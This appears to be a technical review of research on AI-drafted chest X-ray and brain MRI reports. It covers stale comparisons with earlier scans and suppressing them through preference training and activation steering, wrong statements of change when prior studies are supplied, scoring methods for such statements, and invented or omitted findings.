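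That leaves 1.17 lines with a comparison per training report, and the model trained on these reports wrote 1.28. Next-word training pushes a model towards the base rate in its training text, so this is roughly expected. The result shows that a model copies the comparisons left in badly cleaned reports, but not what happens when the reports are clean. Quigley and colleagues' RadTex, which was trained from scratch after whole sentences had been removed, almost never used the words they searched for. The two experiments can't be compared directly because they differ in the cleaning and the amount of training, but RadTex is a reason to doubt the general claim.

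The experiment does support the claim that DPO works with noisy edits. A comparison that GPT-4 missed appears in both versions of the report, so most of its effect on the loss cancels, which does not happen in next-word training. The model therefore learns mainly from the comparisons that GPT-4 removed.

The edited reports were also useful for next-word training, which raised RadGraph-F1 from 0.201 to 0.260, the best score of the five. The team suggests that patients whose reports mention earlier scans tend to be harder cases, so extra training on them helps. The team ran DPO only on the original model, so an obvious next step would be to run it on this improved version.

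### Other preference and reward methods

Most later work of this kind aims at general accuracy. *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) lists methods that reward a model for a high clinical quality score or for satisfying several user preferences at once, and one that trains a model on preference data it generated itself. It describes none of them as aimed at comparisons. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) builds its preference pairs around single findings such as pleural effusion.

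General rewards may even encourage stale comparisons. Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, describe the error categories of GREEN, an automatic score for clinical errors. One category covers comparisons that aren't in the reference report, and another covers comparisons the radiologist made but the draft leaves out. If the radiologist had an earlier scan and wrote "unchanged", a model given a single image can write "unchanged" without penalty in the first category, but can be penalised in the second for leaving it out. Developers who use such a score as a reward therefore need reference reports without comparisons, or a separate penalty for comparisons the model's input can't support.

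Another fix is to remove mentions of missing scans from the prompt, which takes almost no effort. *CCD* (2025) shows a case in which the clinical text given to a model mentions earlier X-rays and a side view, although the model has only one frontal image.

### Building a steering vector

Activation steering needs no training of the model. The idea is that the numbers inside a model differ in a consistent way when a text contains comparisons. Pushing those numbers in the opposite direction should then make comparisons less likely. Li and colleagues build their vector in five steps:

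1. They pair original MIMIC-CXR reports with the same reports from CXR-PRO, the collection that Ramesh and colleagues' deletion program had cleaned. This gives 84,631 pairs that differ, and they use 5,000 for the vectors.
2. They run the image and each version of the report through the model, and record its internal state at the last token in every layer of the part that writes the text. Subtracting the "no history" state from the "with history" state gives a difference vector for each pair.
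3. A language model, gpt-oss:20b, breaks the reports into individual findings and sorts these by type of change, such as improved, worsened, unchanged or device-related.
4. For each class $c$, they take the first principal component of the difference vectors, which is the direction along which these vary most. Call it $p_c$.
5. QR factorisation, a standard procedure in linear algebra, turns the $C$ class directions into vectors $q_1,\ldots,q_C$ of length 1 at right angles to each other. The average of these, rescaled to length 1, is the steering vector $v$.

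While the model writes, the program changes the internal state $h$ at a chosen layer $\ell$ to

$$\tilde h=\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{h/\lVert h\rVert+\lambda v_\ell}{\bigl\lVert h/\lVert h\rVert+\lambda v_\ell\bigr\rVert}$$

where $v_\ell$ is the vector for that layer and $\lambda$ is the strength, which is negative for suppression. The formula changes the direction of $h$ and keeps its length, because later layers may malfunction if they receive unusually large or small values. If $v_\ell$ has length 1 and is at right angles to $h$, a strength of −0.3 turns $h$ by about 17 degrees. The extra computation is negligible.

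PhysioNet, which also hosts CXR-PRO, warns users that the deletions left broken sentences, so the difference between the two versions of a report may reflect bad grammar as well as missing comparisons. As an alternative, the team built a vector from 50 hand-picked pairs, each differing by a single word.

### Does the averaging find a shared direction?

Li and colleagues reason that the clinical content differs between classes while the habit of comparing is common to all of them, so averaging should cancel the content and leave the habit. This is a good reason to average the class directions $p_c$ as they are. But they apply QR factorisation before averaging, which works against isolating the habit.

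Suppose there are two classes, and each class direction is an equal mix of a shared part $s$ and a part of its own, $a$ or $b$. Let all three have length 1 and be at right angles to one another:

$$p_1=\frac{s+a}{\sqrt2},\qquad p_2=\frac{s+b}{\sqrt2}$$

QR leaves the first direction as it is. It removes from the second whatever that has in common with the first, and rescales the remainder:

$$q_1=\frac{s+a}{\sqrt2},\qquad q_2=\frac{s-a+2b}{\sqrt6}$$

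Much of the shared part has now gone from the second direction, because it was already in the first. The averages, rescaled to length 1, come out as follows:

| Method | Shared part $s$ | Own part $a$ | Own part $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of $p_1$ and $p_2$ | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| QR, then average | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| QR with the two classes swapped, then average | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.21 |

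With four classes of this kind, the shared part is 0.89 in the plain average and 0.81 after QR, while the part specific to the last class rises from 0.22 to 0.45. The steering vector would still point mostly in the shared direction, but less closely than the plain average does, and it would lean towards whichever class came last.

There is also a problem with signs. A principal component has no natural sign, so $p_2$ and $-p_2$ are equally valid results, and the published algorithm has no step to align them. If $p_2$ came out reversed in the two-class example, the shared part after QR would fall from 0.79 to 0.21. (A plain average would lose it entirely, so the signs need fixing with either method.)

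The paper also describes the vector as orthogonal to the model's representation of the image, but none of the five steps ensures this. QR makes the class directions orthogonal to each other, but the steering vector is still a combination of those directions. If they all carry some information about effusions, for example, the steering vector can carry it too.

The vector could still work, since a rough direction may be good enough, but the experiments don't show that QR helps. The main alternative vector in the tests, which performed worse, uses neither the classes nor QR, so the advantage could come entirely from sorting the findings into classes. The tests don't include a plain average of the same class directions, with their signs aligned, which would isolate the effect of QR.

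### Results on BiomedGPT

Li and colleagues worked only with impressions and scored up to 1,000 test cases from each collection. Their main model was BiomedGPT, in which every text-writing layer uses the image directly. They measured comparisons with the FilBERT score, which is the probability, according to Ramesh and colleagues' classifier, that a text refers to an earlier scan. They also measured the share of tokens in phrases on a list of comparison terms. They measured accuracy with CheXpert macro-F1, the average agreement with the radiologist's impression over 14 labels.

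| Steering on MIMIC-CXR | FilBERT score | Share of comparison tokens | CheXpert macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2373 | 0.81% | 0.2242 |
| At the attention outputs, λ = −0.3 | 0.1889 | 0.79% | 0.3208 |
| At all layers, λ = −0.3 | 0.2311 | 0.46% | 0.3153 |
| Vector added as an extra input token | 0.2373 | 0.81% | 0.2950 |

The team prefers steering at the attention outputs, where the model has just combined information from different positions. This lowered the FilBERT score by a fifth, and a separate keyword count of sentences with comparisons fell from 0.22 to 0.16 per report. But the share of comparison tokens hardly changed. Steering at all layers nearly halved the token share but barely changed the FilBERT score. Each setting did much better on one of these two measures, so it is hard to say which suppresses comparisons better.

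The token count may be wrong, because a published example lists a share of 0.00 for an unsteered draft that contains "increased", "stable" and "chronic", all of which are on the list. The FilBERT classifier was trained on the same small set of hand-edited reports as the program that cleaned CXR-PRO, so its score may favour a vector made from that program's edits.

Removing comparisons probably doesn't explain most of the rise in macro-F1. When the team supplied the vector as an extra input token, neither measure of comparison changed, but macro-F1 still rose to 0.2950, almost three quarters of the full gain. RadGraph-F1, however, fell from 0.0035 to 0.0026. Those values are suspiciously low, since the models of Banerjee and colleagues scored between 0.17 and 0.26 on reports from the same hospital. Impressions may be harder to match, but scores this close to zero suggest that the drafts share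 almost nothing with the reference reports, or that something went wrong in the scoring.

How the team chose its settings also makes the method look safer. They accept a setting only if macro-F1 doesn't fall, and they report the best setting for each way of steering. A hospital would have to fix the steering strength in advance, using data from other patients.

The evidence that the direction itself matters is stronger. Random vectors, and vectors with the same numbers in shuffled order, did not suppress comparisons. At the best settings, the vector also lowered the FilBERT score on other collections, from 0.2230 to 0.1532 on CheXpert Plus and from 0.1980 to 0.1241 on IU X-ray. The team says the vector came from MIMIC-CXR alone and transferred without any adaptation, but their description of the method also lists the other two collections as sources of pairs. On CheXpert Plus, however, the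 share of comparison tokens rose from 15.8% to 17.2% at the setting with the lowest FilBERT score.

### What the steered drafts leave out

Whole findings disappear in Li and colleagues' own examples, although they describe the effect as surgical. In one, the radiologist's impression was pulmonary edema (fluid in the lung tissue) with effusions on both sides, larger on the left. The unsteered draft compared everything with an earlier date, but it reported a moderate-to-large effusion on the left and a small one on the right, along with a severely enlarged heart, pacemaker leads and "no pneumothorax". The steered draft reads, in full, "mild pulmonary edema with bilateral pleural effusions", which omits the difference between the sides and the negative finding.

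In a worse example, the unsteered draft reports that pulmonary edema has progressed, and the radiologist's impression confirms that there was edema. The steered draft omits the edema and also places the tip of a central line, a long tube that delivers drugs near the heart, in a different vein. Neither draft mentions the most urgent finding, free air in the abdomen.

In both examples the steered draft has the higher macro-F1. Disease labels do not record an effusion's size or side, or which vein a tube ends in, so a short, vague impression can score well. Four published examples can't show how often steering removes true findings. To find out, a radiologist would need to compare steered and unsteered drafts, as in the DPO study.

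### Why the words appear

To find out where the comparisons come from, Li and colleagues looked at BiomedGPT's cross-attention weights, which control how much each part of the image contributes to each word. The weights were concentrated on the windpipe when the model wrote "endotracheal" and on the heart when it wrote "cardiopulmonary". For "unchanged" and "stable", they were spread over the background, tubes and wires.

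The team takes this as a sign that these words come from language habits rather than from the image. That agrees with the base-rate explanation, but four attention maps are weak evidence for it. In one of the examples, "unchanged" describes the tubes and wires, so some attention weight on them is reasonable. And no single place in the image corresponds to a word about change, even when a radiologist uses it correctly. The team accepts that it has shown a correlation and that finding the cause would take further experiments.

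### Other models

Steering had no measurable effect on LLaVA-Med, a medical model that receives the image as a series of extra tokens before the text. Li and colleagues attribute this to its design, and suggest that steering needs a model whose layers keep drawing on the image. But the unsteered LLaVA-Med had a comparison share of 0.0000 and a FilBERT score of only 0.05. It wrote hardly any comparisons, so there was almost nothing to suppress, and the test cannot show whether the design matters.

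Other work suggests that such models can be steered. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues used steering to raise the GREEN scores of three models, including LLaVA-Rad, which is from the same design family as LLaVA-Med. Their data had no references to earlier scans, so they did not measure stale comparisons. They found that the directions linked to errors differed between models, while those linked to good reports overlapped. If the directions linked to stale comparisons also differ, developers will need a new suppression vector for each model.

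The most direct evidence comes from MAIRA-2, which also receives images as tokens among the text. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to break MAIRA-2's internal state into 16,384 directions, and used a language model to describe each one. One was described as "Describing findings without comparison to prior images". In one draft, adding this direction to the internal state changed the description of the lung volumes from "lower" to "low", and that of the outlines of the heart and hila from "unchanged" to "unremarkable".

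An automatic judge gave this edit a perfect score and found no side effects. But "unremarkable" is a new claim, and it is false if the unchanged heart was enlarged. In the BiomedGPT examples, the report instead leaves out the heart altogether. Neither method checks that the model uses the image again before replacing the comparison.

Steering can also cause the error it is meant to prevent. When Bouzid and colleagues added a related direction, for "interval change", a draft that had contained no comparisons then described congestion as "slightly worse" and effusions as "new". Subtracting the direction removed another draft's closing statement that nothing had changed, but that draft still described the heart's outline as "stable".

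MAIRA-2 doesn't seem to have a single, clean direction for comparisons. The language model gave 17 directions the same vague description, about comparing current and prior images, and these descriptions were no better than chance at predicting when the directions were active. Across the 67 directions in the main test, side effects were more common than the intended change. Even the best direction produced the intended change without side effects in only 11.3% of drafts.

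### Turning the suppression off

The main practical advantage of steering is that it is reversible. A program can check whether the patient's record includes a prior study and, if it does, set $\lambda$ to zero. This restores the original model, including its ability to describe change. A model trained only on cleaned reports cannot be switched this way between patients with and without prior studies.

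Switching off the steering helps only if the model can use a prior study. Li and colleagues gave BiomedGPT a single image, so switching it off there would bring back the stale comparisons. A better candidate is a model like MAIRA-2, which accepts an earlier scan but must also report on patients who have none. Such a model already has some information about whether to compare, and steering could suppress the unfounded comparisons it still makes. Li and colleagues did not test this.

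Preference training may also be reversible. Banerjee and colleagues used LoRA, which stores what the model learns in small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. In principle, a hospital could load the DPO matrices only for patients without an earlier scan. That would take slightly more work than changing one number, but readers in the DPO study found no increase in major errors at $\gamma=1$, and nobody has yet done a comparable reading of steered drafts. With either method, switching off the suppression restores both the correct and incorrect statements the model makes about change.

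## Wrong statements of change when an earlier scan is supplied

The direct way to prevent stale comparisons is to give the model the scans that the radiologist compared, so that it no longer has to guess. It can still describe the change wrongly. It may copy an outdated sentence from the old report, reverse the direction of a change, call a finding new because the old report left it out, or compare with the wrong scan.

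### Supplying the earlier studies

Kang and colleagues paired reports from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert Plus with as much of the radiologist's context as the records contained: all views of the chest, the indication, the technique, and earlier studies with their reports. The resulting dataset, C-SRRG, has 181,874 training samples for findings and 405,972 for impressions. The team wrote separate prompts for patients with and without earlier studies. The prompt for those with earlier studies instructs the model to compare the new images with the old ones and note any changes, so its wording indicates that a comparison is possible.

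The paper reports that training with this context reduced "temporal hallucinations", its term for stale comparisons, by 12.2% for findings and 18.0% for impressions. These are percentage-point drops in the keyword count above, equivalent to relative reductions of 53% and 41%. That test supplied no context, so the figures don't show how often a model with an earlier scan describes the change wrongly.

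The team also tested the trained model with more and more context. On the main test set, its agreement with the reference reports on diseases rose from 40.6 out of 100 with a single image to 43.2 with all views, the indication and the technique. Adding the comparison section and the earlier studies raised it only to 43.4. For impressions, the same steps raised the score from 51.6 to 55.9 and then to 57.1. Disease labels don't record size, so this score misses much of what an earlier scan adds.

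Two of the three models in the study could take only two images. A model with this limit cannot take an old scan as well as new frontal and side views, so it may have to rely on the text of the old report.

### Copying the old report

A patient in intensive care may have a chest X-ray every day, and consecutive reports are often nearly the same, so a model can score quite well by copying the previous report. *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* used copied reports as a baseline on MIMIC-CXR. GPT-5, GPT-4o and MedGemma scored only slightly higher than this baseline. UniRG-CXR scored clearly higher, including on reports of new, worsening and improving disease. The other three models may have relied heavily on the old text, though a poor report written from scratch could get the same score.

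In *Longitudinal Report Generation for Multimodal Brain MRI*, Patel and Liu (2026) tested the same shortcut on brain scans and compared it with BrainDiff, a model they had trained to describe changes between two scans.

| Measure | Test site | Copied old report | BrainDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared clinical content | Internal | 0.242 | 0.244 |
| Shared clinical content | External | 0.262 | 0.205 |
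| Kinds of change | Internal | 0.009 | 0.266 |
| Kinds of change | External | 0.022 | 0.196 |

The first measure, which scores content, is a version of RadGraph-F1. The second, macro-MCC, measures how well the draft and the reference report agree on whether anything is new, worse, better or resolved. A score of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. At the external site, the outdated reports scored higher than BrainDiff on content but barely better than chance on change.

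Copying also carries old comparisons forward. "The effusion has increased" may have been true when the radiologist wrote it, but it describes the change between two older scans. Patel and Liu remove such statements from the old report before giving it to the model. In their main collection, this cut the share of old reports containing these statements from 85.9% to 2.5%. Developers could do the same for chest X-rays. But the cleaned report still contains the old findings, some of which may be wrong or out of date.

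### Misleading reports and the wrong patient's scan

Lee, Kim and Choi (2026), in *MC-CXR*, measured how much a wrong report or scan can sway a model from a correct answer. For each of 240 MIMIC-CXR cases, a radiologist confirmed the main finding and chose a plausible but wrong alternative. The team kept the current image the same and added one piece of context, either genuine or misleading. For the misleading old report, the radiologist rewrote the real one to describe the alternative finding but kept details such as location and severity. The misleading earlier X-ray came from a different patient who had the alternative finding.

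Ten models chose one of 12 labels for each image. The team then counted how often the added context led a model to a wrong answer in cases it had answered correctly from the image alone. The table gives averages across the models.

| Added context | Wrong answers with genuine context | Wrong answers with misleading context | Share of the latter that match the planted finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indication | 31.3% | 45.6% | 64.2% |
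| Old report | 28.1% | 60.9% | 64.7% |
| Preliminary note on the current scan | 13.3% | 78.1% | 85.3% |
| Earlier X-ray | 29.2% | 35.7% | 18.0% |
| Arrow drawn on the current image | 42.4% | 61.7% | 16.5% |

A misleading old report overturned twice as many correct answers as a genuine one, usually in favour of the planted finding. With scans, another patient's X-ray overturned 35.7% of correct answers, but the patient's own earlier X-ray still overturned 29.2%, so most of the disruption probably came from adding a second image. Over all 240 cases, GPT-5.5 was right 30.8% of the time with the correct patient's earlier scan and 29.2% with the other patient's. Because its answers depended so little on whose scan it received, it is unlikely to detect a mix-up.

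The absolute rates probably exaggerate the effect of context. From the image alone, the models were right in only 8.3% to 35.8% of cases, and guessing would give 8.3%. Many of the correct answers were therefore lucky guesses, which almost any change to the input could overturn. A genuine old report may also describe a different disease from the current one. The gap between genuine and misleading context, which was 33 percentage points for the old report and 6.5 for the earlier X-ray, is more informative. The models also had to choose a single label, which is a much narrower task than writing a report.

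When Lee and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to prefer the image over the context when the two conflicted, the misleading old report overturned 37.0% of 73 correct answers instead of 54.8%. Only naming the image as the main evidence made no clear difference. The team didn't repeat the test with genuine context, so the first prompt may also make the model ignore useful information.

### When the old report and the scans disagree

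An old report can also mislead by leaving something out. The supplement to *TIM* (2026), a paper on a chest X-ray model that takes two scans as input, reproduces two consecutive MIMIC-CXR reports on one patient. The first does not mention the heart, and the second describes it as "mildly enlarged but unchanged", a comparison the radiologist could only have made from the earlier image. A program that compared the two texts would wrongly label the enlargement as new.

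In this invented example, the old report, the old image and the new image all differ. A patient has chest X-rays on Monday and Wednesday, and on Tuesday a doctor puts a needle into the left side of the chest. Monday's report reads "No pleural effusion", but the radiologist missed a small effusion on the left. Wednesday's image shows a moderate one.

| How the model arrives at its sentence | Draft | Error |
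|---|---|---|
| Copies Monday's report | No pleural effusion. | Omits the effusion |
| Compares Wednesday's image with Monday's report | New moderate left pleural effusion. | Wrong onset |
| Compares the two images in the wrong order | Small left pleural effusion, decreased. | Wrong size and direction |
| Compares Wednesday's image with another patient's, which shows a moderate effusion | Moderate left pleural effusion, unchanged. | Misses the growth |
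| Compares the two images correctly | Moderate left pleural effusion, larger than on Monday. | None |

Calling the effusion "new" would suggest that the needle caused it, perhaps by making the patient bleed. From the correct sentence, the doctor learns that some of the fluid was there before the procedure. A careful radiologist would add that the effusion is visible on Monday's image but missing from that day's report, because a doctor who has both reports will otherwise see a contradiction.

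The reference report can also misstate change. If the radiologist reads the old report without opening the old image and wrongly calls a finding "new", an AI draft that makes the correct comparison will lose marks.

### Scoring statements of change

General scores are poor at detecting these errors. Changing "larger" to "smaller" reverses a sentence's meaning but leaves nearly all its words in place, whereas a faithful paraphrase may change most of them. When Patel and Liu compared the two kinds of edit on brain MRI reports, the wrong report got a higher entity-based score than the faithful paraphrase more than 99% of the time. Two groups have therefore developed scores specifically for statements of change.

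*STRIVE* (Maeng, Kang and Suk, 2026) introduced Longitudinal Change Concordance (LCC). A language model lists every statement in a report describing a finding as new, increased, decreased, resolved or stable. A program then looks in the draft for a match to each statement in the reference report, calculates an F1 score for each of the five labels and averages them. This gives the labels equal weight, even though 2,219 of the 3,275 change statements in the test reports are "stable" and only 87 are "resolved". A coarser version merges "new" with "increased" and "resolved" with "decreased", so it would accept "new" in the example above.

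LCC ignores change statements in the draft that have no counterpart in the reference report. A draft could call every finding "stable" and lose no points for those the radiologist didn't compare. LCC therefore measures how many real changes a draft omits or mislabels, but it misses many invented change statements.

Patel and Liu's score, Rad-Δ, penalises unmatched changes. A small network assigns a status to each finding in the two reports, and a program matches the findings and compares their statuses. The team tested how well the score separated reports with a wrong change from harmlessly reworded ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With simple scripted edits to brain MRI reports, Rad-Δ reached 0.85 at the internal site and 0.87 at the external one, compared with 0.66 and 0.73 for the best alternatives. When a language model wrote the edits more freely, Rad-Δ reached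 only 0.56 and 0.66. On 979 pairs of chest X-rays, its labels agreed closely with radiologist-checked labels (kappa 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement).

### A label for each finding: STRIVE

STRIVE determines what has changed before writing the report. Seven existing models analyze each scan, and a language model combines their results into a list of which findings are present. A second language model then gives each of 12 diseases one of six labels: new, increased, stable, decreased, resolved or none. It receives the old report, the time between the scans, the lists of findings and the estimated probability of each disease on each scan. It doesn't receive the images, which makes growth hard to detect. For example, an effusion could double in size while the estimated probability that it is present rises only from 0.97 to 0.99 (invented figures).

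During training, Maeng and colleagues add a reversed copy of each pair of studies, in which "new" becomes "resolved" and "increased" becomes "decreased". The model therefore trains on as many cases of disease clearing as of disease appearing. If the reports are swapped too, the later report is supplied as the earlier one, and its comparisons may reveal the change the model is supposed to identify.

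The team then trains the labelling model with a reward that averages three scores: whether it gave a changed finding any status, whether the direction is right, and whether the exact label is right. One aim is to score a reversed direction lower than a missed change, but the formula doesn't do this when a report has only one changed finding. If the correct label is "increased", "stable" and "decreased" earn the same reward, because both count as a status and both have the wrong direction.

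Fixed rules then correct contradictions, such as a disease that is absent but "increased". One rule labels a disease "stable" if it is present but has no change label. This is risky because "stable" also means that the disease was there before, so the rule can produce an invented change statement. Maeng and colleagues justify the rule on the grounds that "stable" is the only label that indicates no change. None of the rules uses the time between the scans to reject an implausibly fast change.

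Finally, a language model writes the report from the corrected labels, using a draft from an existing model for detail, and another step adds any missing changes. The team tested the system on 2,058 pairs of studies from 266 patients in Longitudinal-MIMIC, a subset of MIMIC-CXR. The table gives F1 scores for each type of change.

| Change in the reference report | Number | STRIVE | Best of ten other systems |
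|---|---|---|---|
| New | 175 | 0.195 | 0.102 |
| Increased | 410 | 0.316 | 0.113 |
| Decreased | 384 | 0.200 | 0.130 |
| Resolved | 87 | 0.193 | 0.023 |
| Stable | 2,219 | 0.511 | 0.405 |

STRIVE was clearly better than the other systems on every type of change, but it still omitted 46% of the changes in the reference reports. The others omitted between 71% and 87%. On the coarse version of LCC, STRIVE scored 0.394 and the runner-up, MedRAX, scored 0.193. MedRAX receives only the current image, so any change it describes is a guess, yet it scored slightly higher than all nine systems that had the earlier study. Those nine evidently made little use of the earlier study when describing change.

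Removing the labelling step cut STRIVE's coarse score to 0.148 but left its disease F1 almost the same (0.622 instead of 0.620). This is good evidence that the explicit labels improve LCC, but weaker evidence that they make the drafts safer, because about 42% of the positive disease labels in STRIVE's drafts have no match in the reference reports. The rules also give these diseases a change label, and LCC doesn't count the resulting statements as errors.

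### Separating disease from change: TIM

Dong, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIM*, use separate parts of a network to describe the disease on each scan and the change between scans. One part encodes each image on its own. The other treats the two X-rays as the first and last frames of a four-frame video and learns the contents of the two frames in between. Its features for these middle frames represent the change, and training matches them to sentences about change from the radiologists' reports. A language model then writes a report for each scan.

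Dong and colleagues found that about 70% of the disease errors in the drafts for the older scan recurred in the drafts for the newer one. Such errors are hard to notice because the two drafts agree. The older scan already has a radiologist's report, so the second stage of TIM compares the draft for that scan with the real report, lists the diseases the draft got wrong, and gives the model this list when it rewrites the newer scan's report. Three rounds of this raised the disease F1 from 0.483 to 0.511 on the test set that Maeng and colleagues used.

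This method assumes that the old report is right. In the example with the needle, if the model correctly described Monday's small effusion, the program would count that as an error because the old report reads "No pleural effusion". It would then warn the model about effusions just before the model rewrites Wednesday's report.

According to the supplement to *TIM*, the full system's F1 was 0.91 for stable findings, 0.65 for improving ones and 0.35 for worsening ones. Without the video part, the scores were 0.85, 0.52 and 0.30. Despite an overall average of 0.84, the system performs poorly on worsening disease, which is often the most urgent. These scores depend on whether a disease label differs between the two reports, so an effusion that doubles in size would count as stable.

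The supplement also describes a case in which TIM failed to report a change. A radiologist had seen a small consolidation, probably pneumonia, at the base of the right lung. On the next scan it had shrunk so quickly that the radiologist concluded it had probably been fluid overload instead. None of TIM's drafts mentions the opacity or its decrease, although the model had the old report when it first drafted the new one. The case also shows that the time between scans can affect the diagnosis.

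### Learning change from the scans first: BrainDiff

BrainDiff addresses copying differently. Patel and Liu first trained it to predict which kinds of change had occurred from pairs of brain scans, without the old reports. They then trained it to write full reports, using 32,982 pairs of studies and the old reports with their change statements removed. Each training report begins with a short status line, such as "WORSENED. IMPROVED. No other interval change.", so the model must state the kinds of change before it describes individual findings. They delete this line before scoring.

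With the status line alone, the drafts reported 46% of worsening, up from 25% without it. The initial training on scans had little effect on that figure, but on pairs where the disease had only worsened or only improved, it raised the drafts' score for direction of change from 0.650 to 0.714, where 0.5 is chance.

To find out how much the scans contribute, the team trained versions of BrainDiff with different inputs, all of which included the old report.

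| Scans supplied | Kinds of change (macro-MCC) | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.158 | Not available |
| Current scan | 0.226 | 0.646 |
| Both scans | 0.236 | 0.714 |

The old report alone gave about two thirds of the full score for kinds of change. Adding the earlier scan to the current one made no significant difference to that score but helped with direction. Swapping the two scans in the full model's input, while keeping the old report the same, lowered the direction score from 0.714 to 0.409. This is below chance, so the drafts tended to describe the opposite change. That result is expected if the model compares the images, because the swap would not affect a model that only copied the old report.

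Some errors in the direction of change seem to arise when the model writes the report rather than when it compares the scans. Patel and Liu tested BrainDiff partway through its training by comparing the probabilities it gave to general statements of worsening and improvement. These probabilities distinguished patients who had worsened from those who had improved with a score of 0.776, but the written reports scored only 0.647. By the end of training, the two scores were almost equal because the reports had become more accurate and the probabilities less accurate.

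The approach also helped with chest X-rays. Before further training, MAIRA-2 had a macro-MCC of 0.188 on MIMIC-CXR, and Libra, which has a component for aligning features from two scans, had 0.214. Further training with status lines raised MAIRA-2's score to 0.230. These scores are all low, and they depend on automatic labels. Rad-Δ supplied the status labels for both training and scoring BrainDiff, and language models judged its brain MRI reports. A second automatic labeller ranked the brain MRI systems in nearly the same order, but no radiologist has yet checked BrainDiff's statements of change against the scans.

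## Abnormal findings invented or left out

A draft that doesn't mention an earlier scan can still invent or omit abnormalities on the current one. As with stale comparisons, when the model gets little information from the image, how often a phrase appears in the training reports can determine whether the model includes it in the draft.

### How a learned frequency can outweigh the image

Let $M$ mean that the radiologist's report mentions a finding as present, and let $x$ be the image. Bayes's rule gives the odds of a mention once the image is known:

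$$\frac{P(M\mid x)}{P(\text{not }M\mid x)}=\frac{P(M)}{P(\text{not }M)}\times\frac{P(x\mid M)}{P(x\mid \text{not }M)}$$

The first fraction on the right depends only on how common the finding is in reports. The second measures how strongly the image points to it. Next-word training pushes a model towards the odds on the left, so a common finding needs little support from the image and a rare one needs a lot. Two invented cases show the effect:

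| Finding | Reports that mention it | Image multiplies the odds by | Resulting probability | Likelier draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung nodule | 2% | 20 | 29% | Leaves it out |
| Pleural effusion in intensive care | 70% | 0.5 | 54% | Reports it |

In the first case, the image raises the odds of a nodule 20-fold, but a program that always picks the more likely option still omits it. In the second, the image makes an effusion less likely, but the draft still reports one. Both probabilities could be accurate, but the draft states the effusion as fact without showing that its probability was only 54%.

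### Findings that remain when the evidence is gone

Researchers can test whether a finding in a draft report depends on the image by hiding the visible evidence for it. Ruffini, Salmé and colleagues (2026) did this in *SHOVIR* with chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and PadChest-GR, on which boxes mark each abnormality. They covered selected boxes and compared the reports that eight models wrote before and after.

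In this study, a model takes a direct shortcut when it still reports a finding after the box around that finding has been covered. It takes a contextual shortcut when it drops a finding whose box is still visible after other diseases on the image have been covered. Relying on which diseases usually occur together can therefore add a finding or remove one. Both effects varied substantially in size between models and between the two collections, and the models whose reports did best on the usual scores did not always rank highest at using the right part of the image.

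A finding that a model still reports after the affected area is covered isn't always invented. A large effusion can push the heart to one side, so a radiologist might infer the fluid even when it is covered. Covering the area with a blank patch may also change a model's report for reasons unrelated to disease.

In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) dealt with the patch problem by filling each lesion with realistic tissue. As a control, they made an edit of the same shape elsewhere in another copy of the image. Their 219 images with lesions included chest X-rays, breast ultrasound, brain MRI, CT and colonoscopy. They asked nine commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a yes/no question about each image.

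With the lesion intact, the models were right 83% to 89% of the time. After the lesion was erased, they still reported a finding on 41% to 62% of images, compared with 9% to 31% of unedited images that had no lesion. No model reported a finding on a plain grey image, so something in the rest of the image, not the question alone, produced these answers.

A radiologist and a gastroenterologist, who didn't know which images the team had edited, still saw the finding on 16 of the 36 erased images. On the 20 they accepted as clean, the models reported it 43% of the time. The sample is small (the 95% interval is 32% to 56%), but this is still a high rate for findings that a specialist could not see. Changing the prompt did not help much. Three of the models still reported 37% to 66% of erased lesions under every condition the team tried, including a cautionary prompt and the highest reasoning setting.

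*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) reports similar results for chest X-rays alone. It audited eight open-weight models on 2,548 yes/no questions from MIMIC-CXR. One model answered "yes" regardless of the image. Four others used the image, but when the researchers swapped in an X-ray for which the opposite answer was right, these models left about half of their originally correct answers unchanged. Neither of these question-based tests measures how often models invent findings in full reports, where a model can leave a disease unmentioned.

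Gurram and colleagues also tried to train a model not to invent findings, and their results show that such training can lead to omissions. Their small model MedScope-4B, trained on erased and control images, reported only 9.6% of erased lesions and was right on 85% of images with the lesion intact. But on a new set of 100 chest X-rays with a pneumothorax, it answered "absent" every time. Its first training stage had included just four images of a pneumothorax, and the answer to 80% of the training questions about pneumothorax was "absent". After the team added X-rays from 150 patients with a pneumothorax and 150 without, the model detected the condition in 53 of the 100 X-rays and wrongly reported it in 5 of 100 patients who didn't have it.

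### Distances without a scale

Drafts can also contain invented measurements. Jonske and colleagues found that their model ASaRG, and the standard LLaVA design it extends, often gave distances in centimetres, typically from the tip of a breathing tube to the carina, where the windpipe divides. Some of these figures were right, but the models had no length reference and could only guess from the numbers in training reports.

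The version of LLaVA in this study takes images of 336 by 336 pixels. Each pixel spans 1.04 mm if the original X-ray was 35 cm wide, or 1.28 mm if it was 43 cm wide. A gap of 40 pixels could then be 4.2 cm or 5.1 cm, even if the model located both ends perfectly. Doctors use this distance to decide whether to move the tube, and a figure with a decimal point looks like a measurement. Hospital image files usually record the pixel size, so developers could give it to the model or have a separate program measure the distance.

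### How often drafts leave abnormalities out

Omissions were more common than inventions in the drafts that Jonske and colleagues examined. Averaged over all findings, ASaRG had 13.6% false negatives and 6.7% false positives, and LLaVA had 13.8% and 6.2%. ASaRG also receives outlines of up to 212 anatomical structures, abnormalities and foreign objects, but these hardly reduced the omissions.

The 13.6% figure understates how common omissions are. It seems to be a share of all the disease labels checked, most of which are for diseases the patient doesn't have. ASaRG's drafts included only 36% to 40% of the labels that were positive in the reference reports, depending on the length of training.

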